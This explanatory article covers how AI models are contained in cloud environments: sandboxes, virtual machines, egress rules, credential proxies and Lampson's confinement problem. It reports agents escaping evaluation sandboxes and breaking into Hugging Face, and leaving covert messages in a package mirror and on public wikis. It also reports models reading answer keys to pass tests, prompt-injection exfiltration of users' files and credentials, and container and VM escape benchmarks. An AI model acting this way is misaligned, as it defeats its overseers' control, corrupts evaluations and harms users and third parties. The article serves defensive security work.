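# Containment and isolation of AI models in cloud environments

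## What runs in the cloud and what containment has to stop

Containing an AI model means keeping its effects within bounds set by its operator. This is mostly a cloud computing problem, because companies run their most capable models in data centres, on machines that many customers or projects share. The models have network connections and tools that let them run code, edit files and call other software. Most containment techniques come from ordinary computer security, including sandboxes (restricted environments for running untrusted code), network filters, separate hardware and encryption. Unusually, the untrusted party may be the model itself. The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI got out of their evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report the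 following month.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer sends a hosted model a code repository and asks it to find and fix the fault that makes a test fail. The request first reaches a front end, a server that checks the text and puts it into a standard form. In the serving software that NVIDIA's *Overall Architecture* describes, a router then picks machines based on how busy each one is and how much relevant earlier computation it still holds in memory. One group of machines computes an intermediate state from the prompt. Another group receives that state and generates the answer piece by piece, streaming it back through the front end.

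The weights, the numbers learned in training, are in the middle of this path. vLLM, an open-source serving program, runs one worker process for every GPU (the processor that does most of the arithmetic), according to its *Architecture Overview*. Each worker loads its share of the weights into that GPU's memory. A model with 405 billion parameters has roughly 810 gigabytes of weights, or about 50 gigabytes on each of 16 GPUs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner. The programmer only sends and receives text and never handles the weights.

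So far, the model has only produced an answer for somebody to read. To run the failing test, the service needs another program around the model. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of a hosted service by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this program a "harness". The harness is a loop that calls the model, reads its output and routes any tool request to the system that carries it out. It sends the test command to a sandbox, receives text back, and gives that text to the model as new input. A separate session log records each event, so the work is not lost if the harness or the sandbox crashes. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent.

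Anthropic first put the harness, the log and the sandbox into one container. A container is a set of processes that have a restricted view of a machine but share its kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else running on it. Code that the model wrote therefore ran in the same container as credentials for other systems. An attacker who hid instructions in a document, a technique known as prompt injection, could reach those credentials by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic considered giving the credentials narrower rights, but judged that this would mean guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. It moved the credentials out of the model's reach instead. The set-up process builds a repository's access token into the sandbox's connection to that repository, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token. Other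 tokens stay in a vault, a separate store for secrets, and a proxy fetches them and makes the outside call.

The repair may also need a software library that the sandbox lacks. To avoid opening the sandbox to the internet, an operator can run a package mirror and a web cache. The mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of public libraries, and the cache fetches web pages under central rules. OpenAI built its research environment this way. Each run had its own containers with a command line, Python, a browser and package installation. The mirror and the cache stood between these containers and the public internet.

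The last part is the control plane, the systems that create, configure and set permissions for cloud resources. In NVIDIA's design, one control program reads the current load and decides how many workers the service needs, and another adjusts the running machines to match. The programmer's request never passes through the control plane, but an intruder with control-plane rights can start machines, rewrite network rules and grant further rights, and so can remove every other barrier.

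### Thieves, neighbours and the model

Three dangers threaten this arrangement, and they come from different directions.

Either an outsider or an employee could steal a model's weights. A federal jury in January 2026 convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, and in 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. The company told reporters that it had no indication of improper access to weights, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. None of these cases is a confirmed theft of weights,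 but they show that a defence aimed only at outsiders would miss threats from employees.

Tenants, the customers or workloads that share a cloud's infrastructure, may be able to reach one another. The security firm Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in how NVIDIA's container software handled actions that users can attach to a container's start-up. A malicious container could use it to take full control of the host machine. SecurityWeek reported that on a service that lets customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, the attacker might then steal or alter the data and models of everyone else using the same hardware.

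The model itself may act beyond its task without malice on anyone's part. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists cases from the company's own models: one escaped a sandbox to finish a job, another searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and another recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

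| Danger | What the barrier surrounds | Whom it has to stop | What it must still let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The GPU workers and the storage they load from | Outsiders, and staff with access | Answers to users |
| Tenant reaching tenant | Each customer's workload | The customer next door | Use of the shared hardware |
| Model beyond its task | The sandbox and the tools | The agent inside | The actions that the task needs |

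A barrier built for one row can be useless in another. Strict access rules on the weight store won't stop an agent from deleting a database with a credential somebody gave it, and an engineer may still be able to copy the weights of a model that runs in a sealed sandbox. One danger can also lead to another. A hostile tenant who takes over a host may find another tenant's weights there. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* raises the possibility that an insider could use a well-behaved model to give its own weights to a foreign government.

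When an agent does damage, it may be hard to say who or what caused it. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a task with a buried instruction to send out the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was outside the conversation, the user was honest, and the model did as it was told. Results from one prompt are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic drew a narrower lesson. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user, but blocking outgoing traffic or access to the credentials file would have stopped it regardless of who was to blame.

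### Isolation is not containment

Isolation is a barrier that stops one component from reading, changing or reaching another. Containment means that the model's effects stay within bounds, whatever path they take.

Isolation and containment can each exist without the other. A model on a machine with no network, tools or neighbours, which a user can consult only through a screen, is perfectly isolated. But if the user asks it how to poison a water supply and acts on the answer, the model's effects have not been contained. An agent that runs directly on an engineer's laptop, with the engineer's passwords and an open internet connection, has almost no isolation. If it renames some files as asked and then stops, its effects have still stayed within bounds.

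The laptop case is more common, and its weakness is that the good result depends on the agent's tendencies. Training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and classifiers all work by influencing or filtering what the agent tends to do. Anthropic reports that one of its models gave in to about 0.1% of single prompt-injection attempts on a standard benchmark, but to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over a hundred tries. It also reports that an automatic reviewer of agent actions missed about 17% of overeager ones. Those rates are good for a filter, but too high if the filter is the only protection for a production database.

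Isolation can work as designed and still fail to contain an agent. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel) that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that instructions planted in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic concluded that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

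### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns. Even if ordinary access control is flawless and the service sees only the data it needs, it may still leak that data to its owner, usually without any sign to the customer.

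Some routes on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can store the data and return it when the service's owner calls, write it to a file, or send a message. Other routes use things that nobody built for communication. The service can encode data in the bill it issues, because the service's owner gets a copy. It can also use file locks. If a system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the refusal is a yes-or-no signal. With three such files, one for the data and two to keep sender and receiver in step, a service that may only read files can transmit a stream of bits. The service can also make the whole machine run slightly faster or slower while a cooperating program measures the speed. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code will get the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

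Lampson sorted these routes into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the system. (Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.) To close them, he first required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Such a program is confined if it also calls no other program, a condition he named total isolation. Lampson dismissed this as impractical, since even a request to the operating system is a call. He proposed instead a rule of transitivity, which says that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. For the bill and the system load, he added that the caller must fix in advance what goes into them and the operating system must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage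 and limit its rate. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably.

A hosted agent breaks most of these rules in normal use. It has a session log and often a memory that lasts between sessions. It shares caches with other requests, so the speed of an answer can depend on what the machine has recently computed, much like the system-load channel Lampson described. It also calls supporting services that are neither confined nor trustworthy. For example, in the months before the Hugging Face break-in, agents at OpenAI used the package mirror as a simple storage channel by leaving notes there for one another.

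Lampson's problem is harder than containment in one respect, because it requires closing every channel that could leak even a single bit. It is also narrower, because it covers leaked information but not damaging actions, and it allows information to reach the caller. Confinement would therefore count as successful in the case of the poisoner at the screen.

### Egress, trust and damage in one example

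Suppose the operator in the example of the programmer's failing test wants a guarantee that code in the sandbox cannot reach the public internet. The operator permits no egress (network traffic that leaves an environment) except requests to the package mirror.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It includes the kernel or other layer that keeps the code inside the sandbox, the network rule, and every control-plane account that can change the rule. If the mirror can fetch packages from the internet, it is also included, though people often overlook it, because a fault there could let the sandboxed code request anything, not just libraries. The model should not be part of the trusted computing base, but a design that relies on the model's good behaviour for this guarantee makes it part of that base.

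Blast radius is the most damage a component could do if it failed or an attacker took it over. A sandbox that holds a copy of one repository and a token that works only for that repository puts only that repository at risk. When all sandboxes share the same password to the mirror, as they did in many OpenAI research runs, a single bad run can interfere with a service the others depend on. Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and its size, and says that better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood while the potential damage keeps growing as agents receive more access. By 2026 Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. In April 2026, however, it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too large.

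### Why test environments have fewer safeguards

The public version of a model comes with protections that are separate from any sandbox. Classifiers block dangerous requests, system prompts instruct the model to stay within its task, and in OpenAI's coding product a second model can review risky actions before they run. Evaluators deliberately switch many of these protections off. A test of hacking ability measures little if a filter blocks the exercise, so OpenAI ran its cyber evaluations without the blocking classifiers. It also allowed some agents much more reasoning than customers get. Transformer notes that researchers also use "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of released models. A model still in training may not yet have had the training that makes the finished version cautious.

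Other gaps came from convenience. Some research runs needed web pages or packages, so network rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning more closely when employees used coding agents than during research runs. Staff often modified the sandbox tools for their own work, and three people familiar with the company told reporters that nobody consistently checked those changes for security faults, according to The Indian Express. The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

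After the July break-in, OpenAI measured how much the missing protections mattered. When the models ran with the system prompt and harness of its coding product, their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the exercise fell to less than one percent of its earlier level. OpenAI ran these experiments on its own models and calls them preliminary. They also measure how often a model tries to get out, not how far it would get. In a hacking evaluation, the operator asks the model to break software and removes most of what would restrain it, so the sandbox and the network around it have to limit how far it gets.

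## Isolating the code that a model runs

Code that an agent writes runs on a host computer, and a sandbox determines how much of that computer the code can access. The common options range from an ordinary process, through a container, gVisor and a microVM, to a full virtual machine. They differ mainly in how directly the code can reach the host's kernel. The kernel controls memory, files, devices and network connections for every program, so an attacker who takes it over controls the machine and everything else running on it.

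### Ordinary processes and containers

The simplest tool service starts a new process on the host for each command the model requests. This is the fastest method because the code runs at native speed, as Abhishek Bhardwaj explained in *From fork() to Fleet* (2026), a conference talk drawing on his work on OpenAI's agent infrastructure. But the process shares nearly everything with the host. It has the same file access as the service, and it makes system calls (requests for privileged operations, such as opening a file) directly to the host's kernel. It can also start copies of itself until no other job on the machine can run. An attacker inside the process may try to gain access to root, the most powerful user account, which can read secrets such as login keys. A kernel exploit gives the attacker even more access, because their code then runs with the kernel's privileges and can read the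 memory of every other process.

Some operators keep this arrangement and give the agent a list of forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around them, and the researchers ran each attempt in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that such checks are weak because an application can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see or control what that command launches next. The operating system can, because its rules apply to every process, no matter how it was started.

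Linux builds containers from two kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes a private view of the machine, with its own process numbers, files and network interfaces. Control groups cap the processor time and memory that the group can use, so a runaway loop can exhaust only that group's share. Many operators add seccomp, a filter that blocks chosen system calls or certain uses of them. This leaves less of the kernel open to attack, but Bhardwaj points out that nobody knows in advance which calls an open-ended agent will need. A strict filter therefore breaks legitimate tools until somebody edits it.

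Every container makes its system calls to the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in microVMs, points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them. An attacker can also target the software that starts containers. Rashidi cites "Leaky Vessels", a flaw in the widely used runc program that let a specially built container reach the host's files until developers patched it. Sometimes the attacker needs no flaw, because the operator has given the container too many privileges.

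Setting up a container adds little overhead to a service that runs for hours, but relatively more to a very short job. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that this overhead, or that of a microVM, can be disproportionate for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Its own design aims to start in under 10 milliseconds by using restrictions built into Linux, so, as with containers, the code runs on the host's kernel. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, two sandboxing tools common on developers' laptops, also leave code on the host's kernel. *SideKernel* (2026), a microVM sandbox for Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares. Code in Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but the kernel also enforces a policy on that code, so the answer depends on the type of attacker.

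### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, an open-source tool developed at Google, places a substitute kernel between the agent's code and the real one. This substitute, called the Sentry, intercepts system calls and handles them in an ordinary process without kernel privileges. A companion program, the Gofer, handles access to files. An attacker who finds a bug in either still has only a restricted process on the host, and needs a further exploit to reach the host's kernel. Bhardwaj counts this as a real improvement, but he worries that newer models are becoming good at chaining exploits together.

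The slowdown from gVisor depends on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40 percent. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer, so users would hardly notice the difference. An agent that compiles a large program reads many more files, so gVisor would slow it more. Sandlock adds that some build tools depend on details of Linux system calls that gVisor does not reproduce well.

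A virtual machine gives the agent's code its own kernel. The processor runs this guest kernel in a separate mode, so an agent that becomes root, or even takes over the guest kernel, still doesn't control the host. To escape, the agent has to exploit flaws in the host software that serves the guest. This software consists of KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and the virtual machine monitor, a program that sets up the guest and emulates devices such as a disk and a network card.

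The "micro" in microVM refers to the monitor, and the guest can be a complete Linux system. QEMU, a long-established monitor for full virtual machines, supports many processors and devices. Many escapes have targeted its device code, which is written in C. Google developed crosvm, a smaller monitor written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C. Amazon's Firecracker grew out of crosvm. These newer monitors imitate fewer devices and can confine each one separately, so a flaw in the disk component does not necessarily give access to the network. A full virtual machine is not a stronger barrier than a microVM, because both rely on the same hardware boundary and the full machine exposes more host code there in return for features such as a display.

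| Arrangement | Shared with the host | What an attacker must defeat | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Kernel, files, processor and memory | Ordinary user permissions | None in speed |
| Container | Kernel | The kernel, the container software or a careless configuration | Set-up time; filters may break tools |
| gVisor | Kernel, through a narrower interface | gVisor, then the host's kernel | Slower file access; some tools fail |
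| MicroVM | Hardware, KVM and a small monitor | KVM or the monitor's few devices, often both | Memory and GPUs are harder to share |
| Full virtual machine | Hardware, KVM and a large monitor | KVM or the monitor's many devices, often both | Slower start, more memory |

A Firecracker microVM boots in about 125 milliseconds, fast enough for Tracekit Box to give every job its own machine. SideKernel lists Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services among Firecracker's users, along with E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which host sandboxes for agents. Other overheads are harder to quantify. Each switch between guest and host takes time, and the host can reclaim spare memory only if the guest releases it. A sandbox with direct access to a GPU normally has to take the whole device, although some hardware and drivers can divide one, according to the written version of Bhardwaj's talk. NVIDIA's security testers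 still consider the overhead of virtualisation often modest compared with the time spent on model calls, and they recommend virtualisation over any sandbox that shares the host's kernel.

This ranking is based more on reasoning about design than on experiments. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems with fine-grained permission systems on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much safety an operator gains by putting effort into one instead of the other.

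### Bhardwaj's case for microVMs

In his talk on July 1, 2026, Bhardwaj argued that a sandbox must treat generated code as untrusted even if the model is not malicious, because an overzealous agent might try to get root just to finish its task. If the code runs in a plain process, a container or gVisor, a successful chain of exploits reaches the host's kernel and may expose other users' data. During training, it could expose OpenAI's own infrastructure and model weights.

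In Bhardwaj's experience, agents also work best with a complete Linux machine because their training data contains so much Linux. He said that teams that start with something lighter keep running into missing functions and end up wanting a virtual machine anyway. He advised start-ups to use microVMs from the beginning.

Bhardwaj defended the performance overhead by arguing that engineers can work around it but can't undo a security breach. For example, an operator can keep a pool of started sandboxes waiting, though these tie up memory and processors while idle. It can also save the memory of a running microVM and restore copies in milliseconds when requests arrive. To let a long job survive the loss of its machine, the service can save only the parts of the disk that have changed. Bhardwaj gave no benchmarks for any of this, and the overhead is harder to accept in research, which needs huge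 numbers of parallel runs, than in a product that starts one sandbox for a waiting user.

To escape, an attacker would have to get through KVM and the device code. He called this much harder, but said "it has been seen" and that he expected to see more of it with newer models. About two weeks later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. As The Stack, a technology news site, noted, OpenAI's account did not blame the design of the sandboxes. The agents got out through a flaw in a package service that the company had deliberately connected to the sandboxes, not through the host machine, which is the path a microVM blocks.

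### Anthropic's three patterns

In May 2026, Anthropic described the different barriers it had built for three products, depending on where the code runs and who supervises it.

When Claude runs code for a user of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, it does so in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user's computer is not at risk, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps tenants apart. The drawbacks are that Claude's files last only for the session and that Claude cannot access the user's own files. Anthropic spent most of its security review on the newer parts around the container, such as network settings and internal logins, because gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attacks by well-funded adversaries.

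Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may have deserved approval, but Anthropic also observed that people paid less attention as the prompts piled up. It added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, where the agent can read files and write within its workspace without asking and the network is off by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. The drop doesn't show that the agent causes less damage, though users may pay more attention to the prompts that remain.

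Human approval remains a weak point in this design. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions for each command, and a planted instruction or a tired user's approval can cause a command to run without them. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupt the agent more. NVIDIA recommends stricter rules that require new approval for every exception, store no permissions, and enforce an organisation's list of forbidden files even if the user approves access.

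The sandbox can also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A malicious project could therefore run code as soon as somebody opened it. Rashidi checked two published flaws of this type, including one that could leak a user's Anthropic access keys, against the US government's vulnerability database. Anthropic fixed the problem by leaving project settings unread until the user had agreed to trust the folder.

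Claude Cowork serves office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. Anthropic therefore gave it a fixed boundary, a full virtual machine that runs on the user's computer under Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. On the host, the guest can access only the folder that the user selects and a settings folder. The user's stored credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Administrators can limit which folders users share, and a folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms, two of which operate outside the guest kernel and would still hold if the agent became root in the guest.

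### Moving the agent loop and losing sight of the guest

Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, including the harness, which is the loop around the model. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, because no process outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the harness to the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine.

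Anthropic judges the security impact to be minimal, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections that code can use. This is reasonable for commands the model runs, but the loop now runs outside the virtual machine, so a flaw in how it handles model output matters more. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to other software, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed direct access to a database or another process on the host. Cowork now treats them like any other program the user installs.

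The virtual machine caused another problem for corporate customers. Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the processes on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Because the virtual machine isolated Claude from the rest of the computer, this software could detect only a single process and could not monitor what ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

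One possible answer is to run the supervisor in its own virtual machine. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) does this, using processor features meant to keep even the host from reading the memory of either the agent's machine or the supervisor's. The supervisor checks every file and network request, holds the credentials and writes the log. An agent that takes over its own guest kernel still cannot change the rules or erase the log. In tests on a development board, file performance and the delay for small network messages worsened by less than 15%, but one measure of network throughput fell by 51–70%. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this drop to matter little for typical agent tasks. The log covers requests that leave the agent's machine but not everything the agent computes inside it, so an administrator would recover only part of the lost visibility.

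### Tests of container escape

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the University of Oxford on a benchmark for container escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its 18 tasks, each set in a container with a deliberately introduced weakness. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the container software and its settings, and six involve the kernel. The model gets a command line and is told to escape, but not what the weakness is. To succeed, it must read a file on the host machine, outside the container. The host is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still inside another sandbox.

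In the first round, each model had five tries at every task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per try. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The strongest models did well on tasks that should take a security professional less than half an hour, many of which involved ordinary configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time on tasks of middle difficulty, and no model solved any task in the two hardest groups. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try often. Scores also depended on whether a model kept trying. GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, less than its predecessor, but in 92.3% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out.

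Newer models surpassed these results within months. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries, but its budget of 100 million tokens per run was forty times the original, so the comparison overstates how much the model itself had improved. In all 14 of its failed runs, the model crashed the sandbox while attempting an exploit. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention in a real system and end the agent's access. However, a kernel crash on a shared host would also take down every container on that host.

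The scores show that containers need patching and careful configuration, but they do not measure the odds of escape from a container that has both, because each task has a planted weakness and no monitoring. The models also found four routes the researchers had not intended, including one that used default login details left in the surrounding virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating plain Docker, the most familiar container software, as insufficient by default. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor as the minimum, with further container restrictions inside it.

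### Tests of virtual machine escape

That benchmark excluded attacks on hypervisors. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an informal test of such an attack. A tester with preview access to OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber asked the model to break out of a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer and read a file on the host.

The tester counted three escapes, but in the first the agent attacked a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel and only crashed the machine, without gaining control. After an update, the agent escaped by combining two flaws in a networking library. Developers had already fixed both flaws in newer versions, but not in the older Linux release on the test machine. The tester then built the latest version of QEMU with only the features the test needed. Over roughly 12 hours, with the tester mainly restarting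 the computer when it froze, the agent found several previously unknown flaws and combined three of them with an older one into a reliable escape.

The test involved only one machine and one tester, so it cannot establish a success rate. The conditions also helped the agent. It logged in to the virtual machine from outside, so it could keep working if the guest crashed, and it could download code and research papers. The host's protections against processor flaws were switched off, although the agent found that weakness too unreliable to use. Even so, the final escape went through current software, and the tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain a capable hacking agent. Schneier (2026) endorsed that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

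The agent did not escape from Firecracker, though it froze the host there too, through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed upstream. Trail of Bits called Firecracker a substantially harder target and said the agent might have succeeded with more time. This fits Bhardwaj's argument that a small monitor removes much of the device code an attacker could use. It also fits the argument's limit, which is that the host's kernel still runs underneath. One of the QEMU flaws was in a feature that a QEMU maintainer, quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, said was needed only for Windows XP and 2003.

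Claude Cowork, a commercial product from Anthropic, had a similar problem in July, two months after Anthropic described the hypervisors in its products as dependable. The security company Accomplish AI said it had used a Linux flaw to get Cowork out of its local virtual machine and into the host Mac, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. A flaw of this kind normally gives control of the guest, not the host. Accomplish AI's advice to restrict folder access suggests that shared folders may have provided the route to the host. Linux developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, and Anthropic had reportedly made cloud execution the default for Cowork, so the remaining risk was to users who still ran it locally.

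Trail of Bits recommends fast updates, as few features as possible, active monitoring, and a fresh environment with a time limit for each job. One of Schneier's readers objected to the test, arguing that virtual machines were first designed to let several trusted systems share a computer, not to hold an attacker. Another doubted that the agent would have had much success without outside research. A run with the network cut off would have tested that objection, but Trail of Bits did not report one.

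## Controlling what a model can reach over the network

A program can do harm without breaking out of its virtual machine. If the machine has an open internet connection, the program can upload every file it can read, probe the company's internal systems or attack somebody else's website. Tuttle (2026), writing for Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes, said in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that isolation without egress control "contains the process, not its consequences". An operator can cut the connection completely, but many agents need to copy a repository, install a library or call a model. Most operators therefore let some traffic through and have to decide which.

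### Default-deny rules and proxies

Under default-deny egress, the network blocks all outgoing traffic unless a rule permits it. The rules usually form an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations. Products differ in whether they start with default-deny. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes sandboxes in which a customer turns on default-deny by writing a list of allowed hosts. A Vercel sandbox has unrestricted internet access until the customer chooses either an allowlist or a mode that blocks everything.

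Operators can also change the rules while a sandbox runs. They can allow access to a package registry (a public library of software components) during set-up, then close the network before the agent's own code starts. Vercel and Cloudflare both support this without a restart. Set-up is the weak point, because some packages run their own code during installation, while the network is still open.

A proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them on, often enforces the restrictions. Encryption limits what it can check. Most web traffic uses TLS, which hides the content of a request but usually leaves the destination's name readable when the connection opens. Vercel's firewall compares that name with a list of approved destinations and, if it matches, lets the rest of the connection's traffic through unread. Vercel acknowledges that a program can announce an approved name and then, inside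 the encrypted connection, request a different site on the same infrastructure. Many providers reject such requests, but the firewall does not block them by default.

The proxy has to decrypt a request to check its contents. Cloudflare and Vercel create a separate certificate authority (an issuer of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity) for each sandbox and make the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then read each request and apply finer rules, such as letting the agent submit results to one page of a service but not read anything else there.

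A decrypting proxy can also add a credential to a request after it leaves the sandbox, as Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes. Like Anthropic's vault for tokens, this lets the agent use the credential without being able to copy it. The agent can still do anything the credential permits at that destination, so the credential needs narrow permissions.

This arrangement adds the proxy to the trusted computing base, and proxies have bugs. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, kept users' keys in a proxy on the host. A researcher at Endor Labs found that a change to a third-party add-on could make the proxy send keys to destinations the user had not approved, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*. The flaw, which did not involve a failure of the microVM, affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub,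 until Docker released a fix on November 30, 2026.

### Package mirrors and cached web access

Package mirrors and web caches replace direct internet access with an internal service. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, found that ordinary code in ChatGPT's sandbox, for example, could not reach the internet, but package installers could fetch libraries through internal proxies. A separate, more privileged tool could download files from selected public addresses.

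"Cached" can describe two kinds of service. One answers only from copies of pages already collected. The other fetches a page from the live internet when it has no copy, so the agent's request still causes outside traffic. Even a request to read a page can carry information out, because an agent can put data into the address it asks for. OpenAI limits ChatGPT's web search for this reason, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code* (2026).

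Live web access may also let a model write to sites. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment used the company's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents on what seemed to be a web research test had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, noted that their web access was supposedly controlled. An operator who wants to provide read-only access therefore has to block writing explicitly and check what counts as writing on each site.

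### Where to enforce the rules

An operator can enforce egress rules inside the sandbox, on the host that runs it, or at the edge of the cluster (the group of machines the host belongs to). The choice affects what information a rule can be based on and how an attacker could defeat it.

| Place | What a rule there can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | Which session or program made the request | An agent that becomes root may be able to change the rule |
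| On the host | Which sandbox sent the request, and its content if the proxy decrypts it | A flaw in the proxy or the host exposes every sandbox on the machine |
| At the cluster edge | The source and destination of all traffic leaving the cluster | Traffic between machines inside the cluster never crosses it |

Vercel puts its firewall on the host, outside the microVM, so that an agent with full control of its guest system still cannot switch the firewall off. Cloudflare also runs its proxy outside the sandbox, on the same machine.

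A firewall at the cluster edge still works if an attacker takes over a host, but it has less information about where a request began. If code in a sandbox gets an internal package service to fetch a forbidden page, the request reaches the firewall from the package service. The firewall lets it through because that service is allowed to use the internet.

Since the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has required two independent layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster. It has also added controls meant to stop a workload, or an internal service that an agent has taken over, from rewriting its own network rules.

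### An allowlist grants functions

Putting an address on an allowlist lets the agent use every function that address offers. Anthropic learned this from the Claude Cowork case, in which a user's documents left through Anthropic's own domain, which was on the allowlist.

The planted file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use the company's models. The service uses such a key to identify which account is making a request. When Claude used the key to upload the documents, the egress proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist.

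*Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security company PromptArmor published two days after Cowork's release, describes an attack of this kind. PromptArmor said that the same flaw had been discovered in Claude Code in October 2025, before Cowork's release, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026). At that stage Anthropic advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files, although Cowork is meant to work on a person's documents.

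Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to do whatever the destination allows. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. By permitting its own API, it had also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

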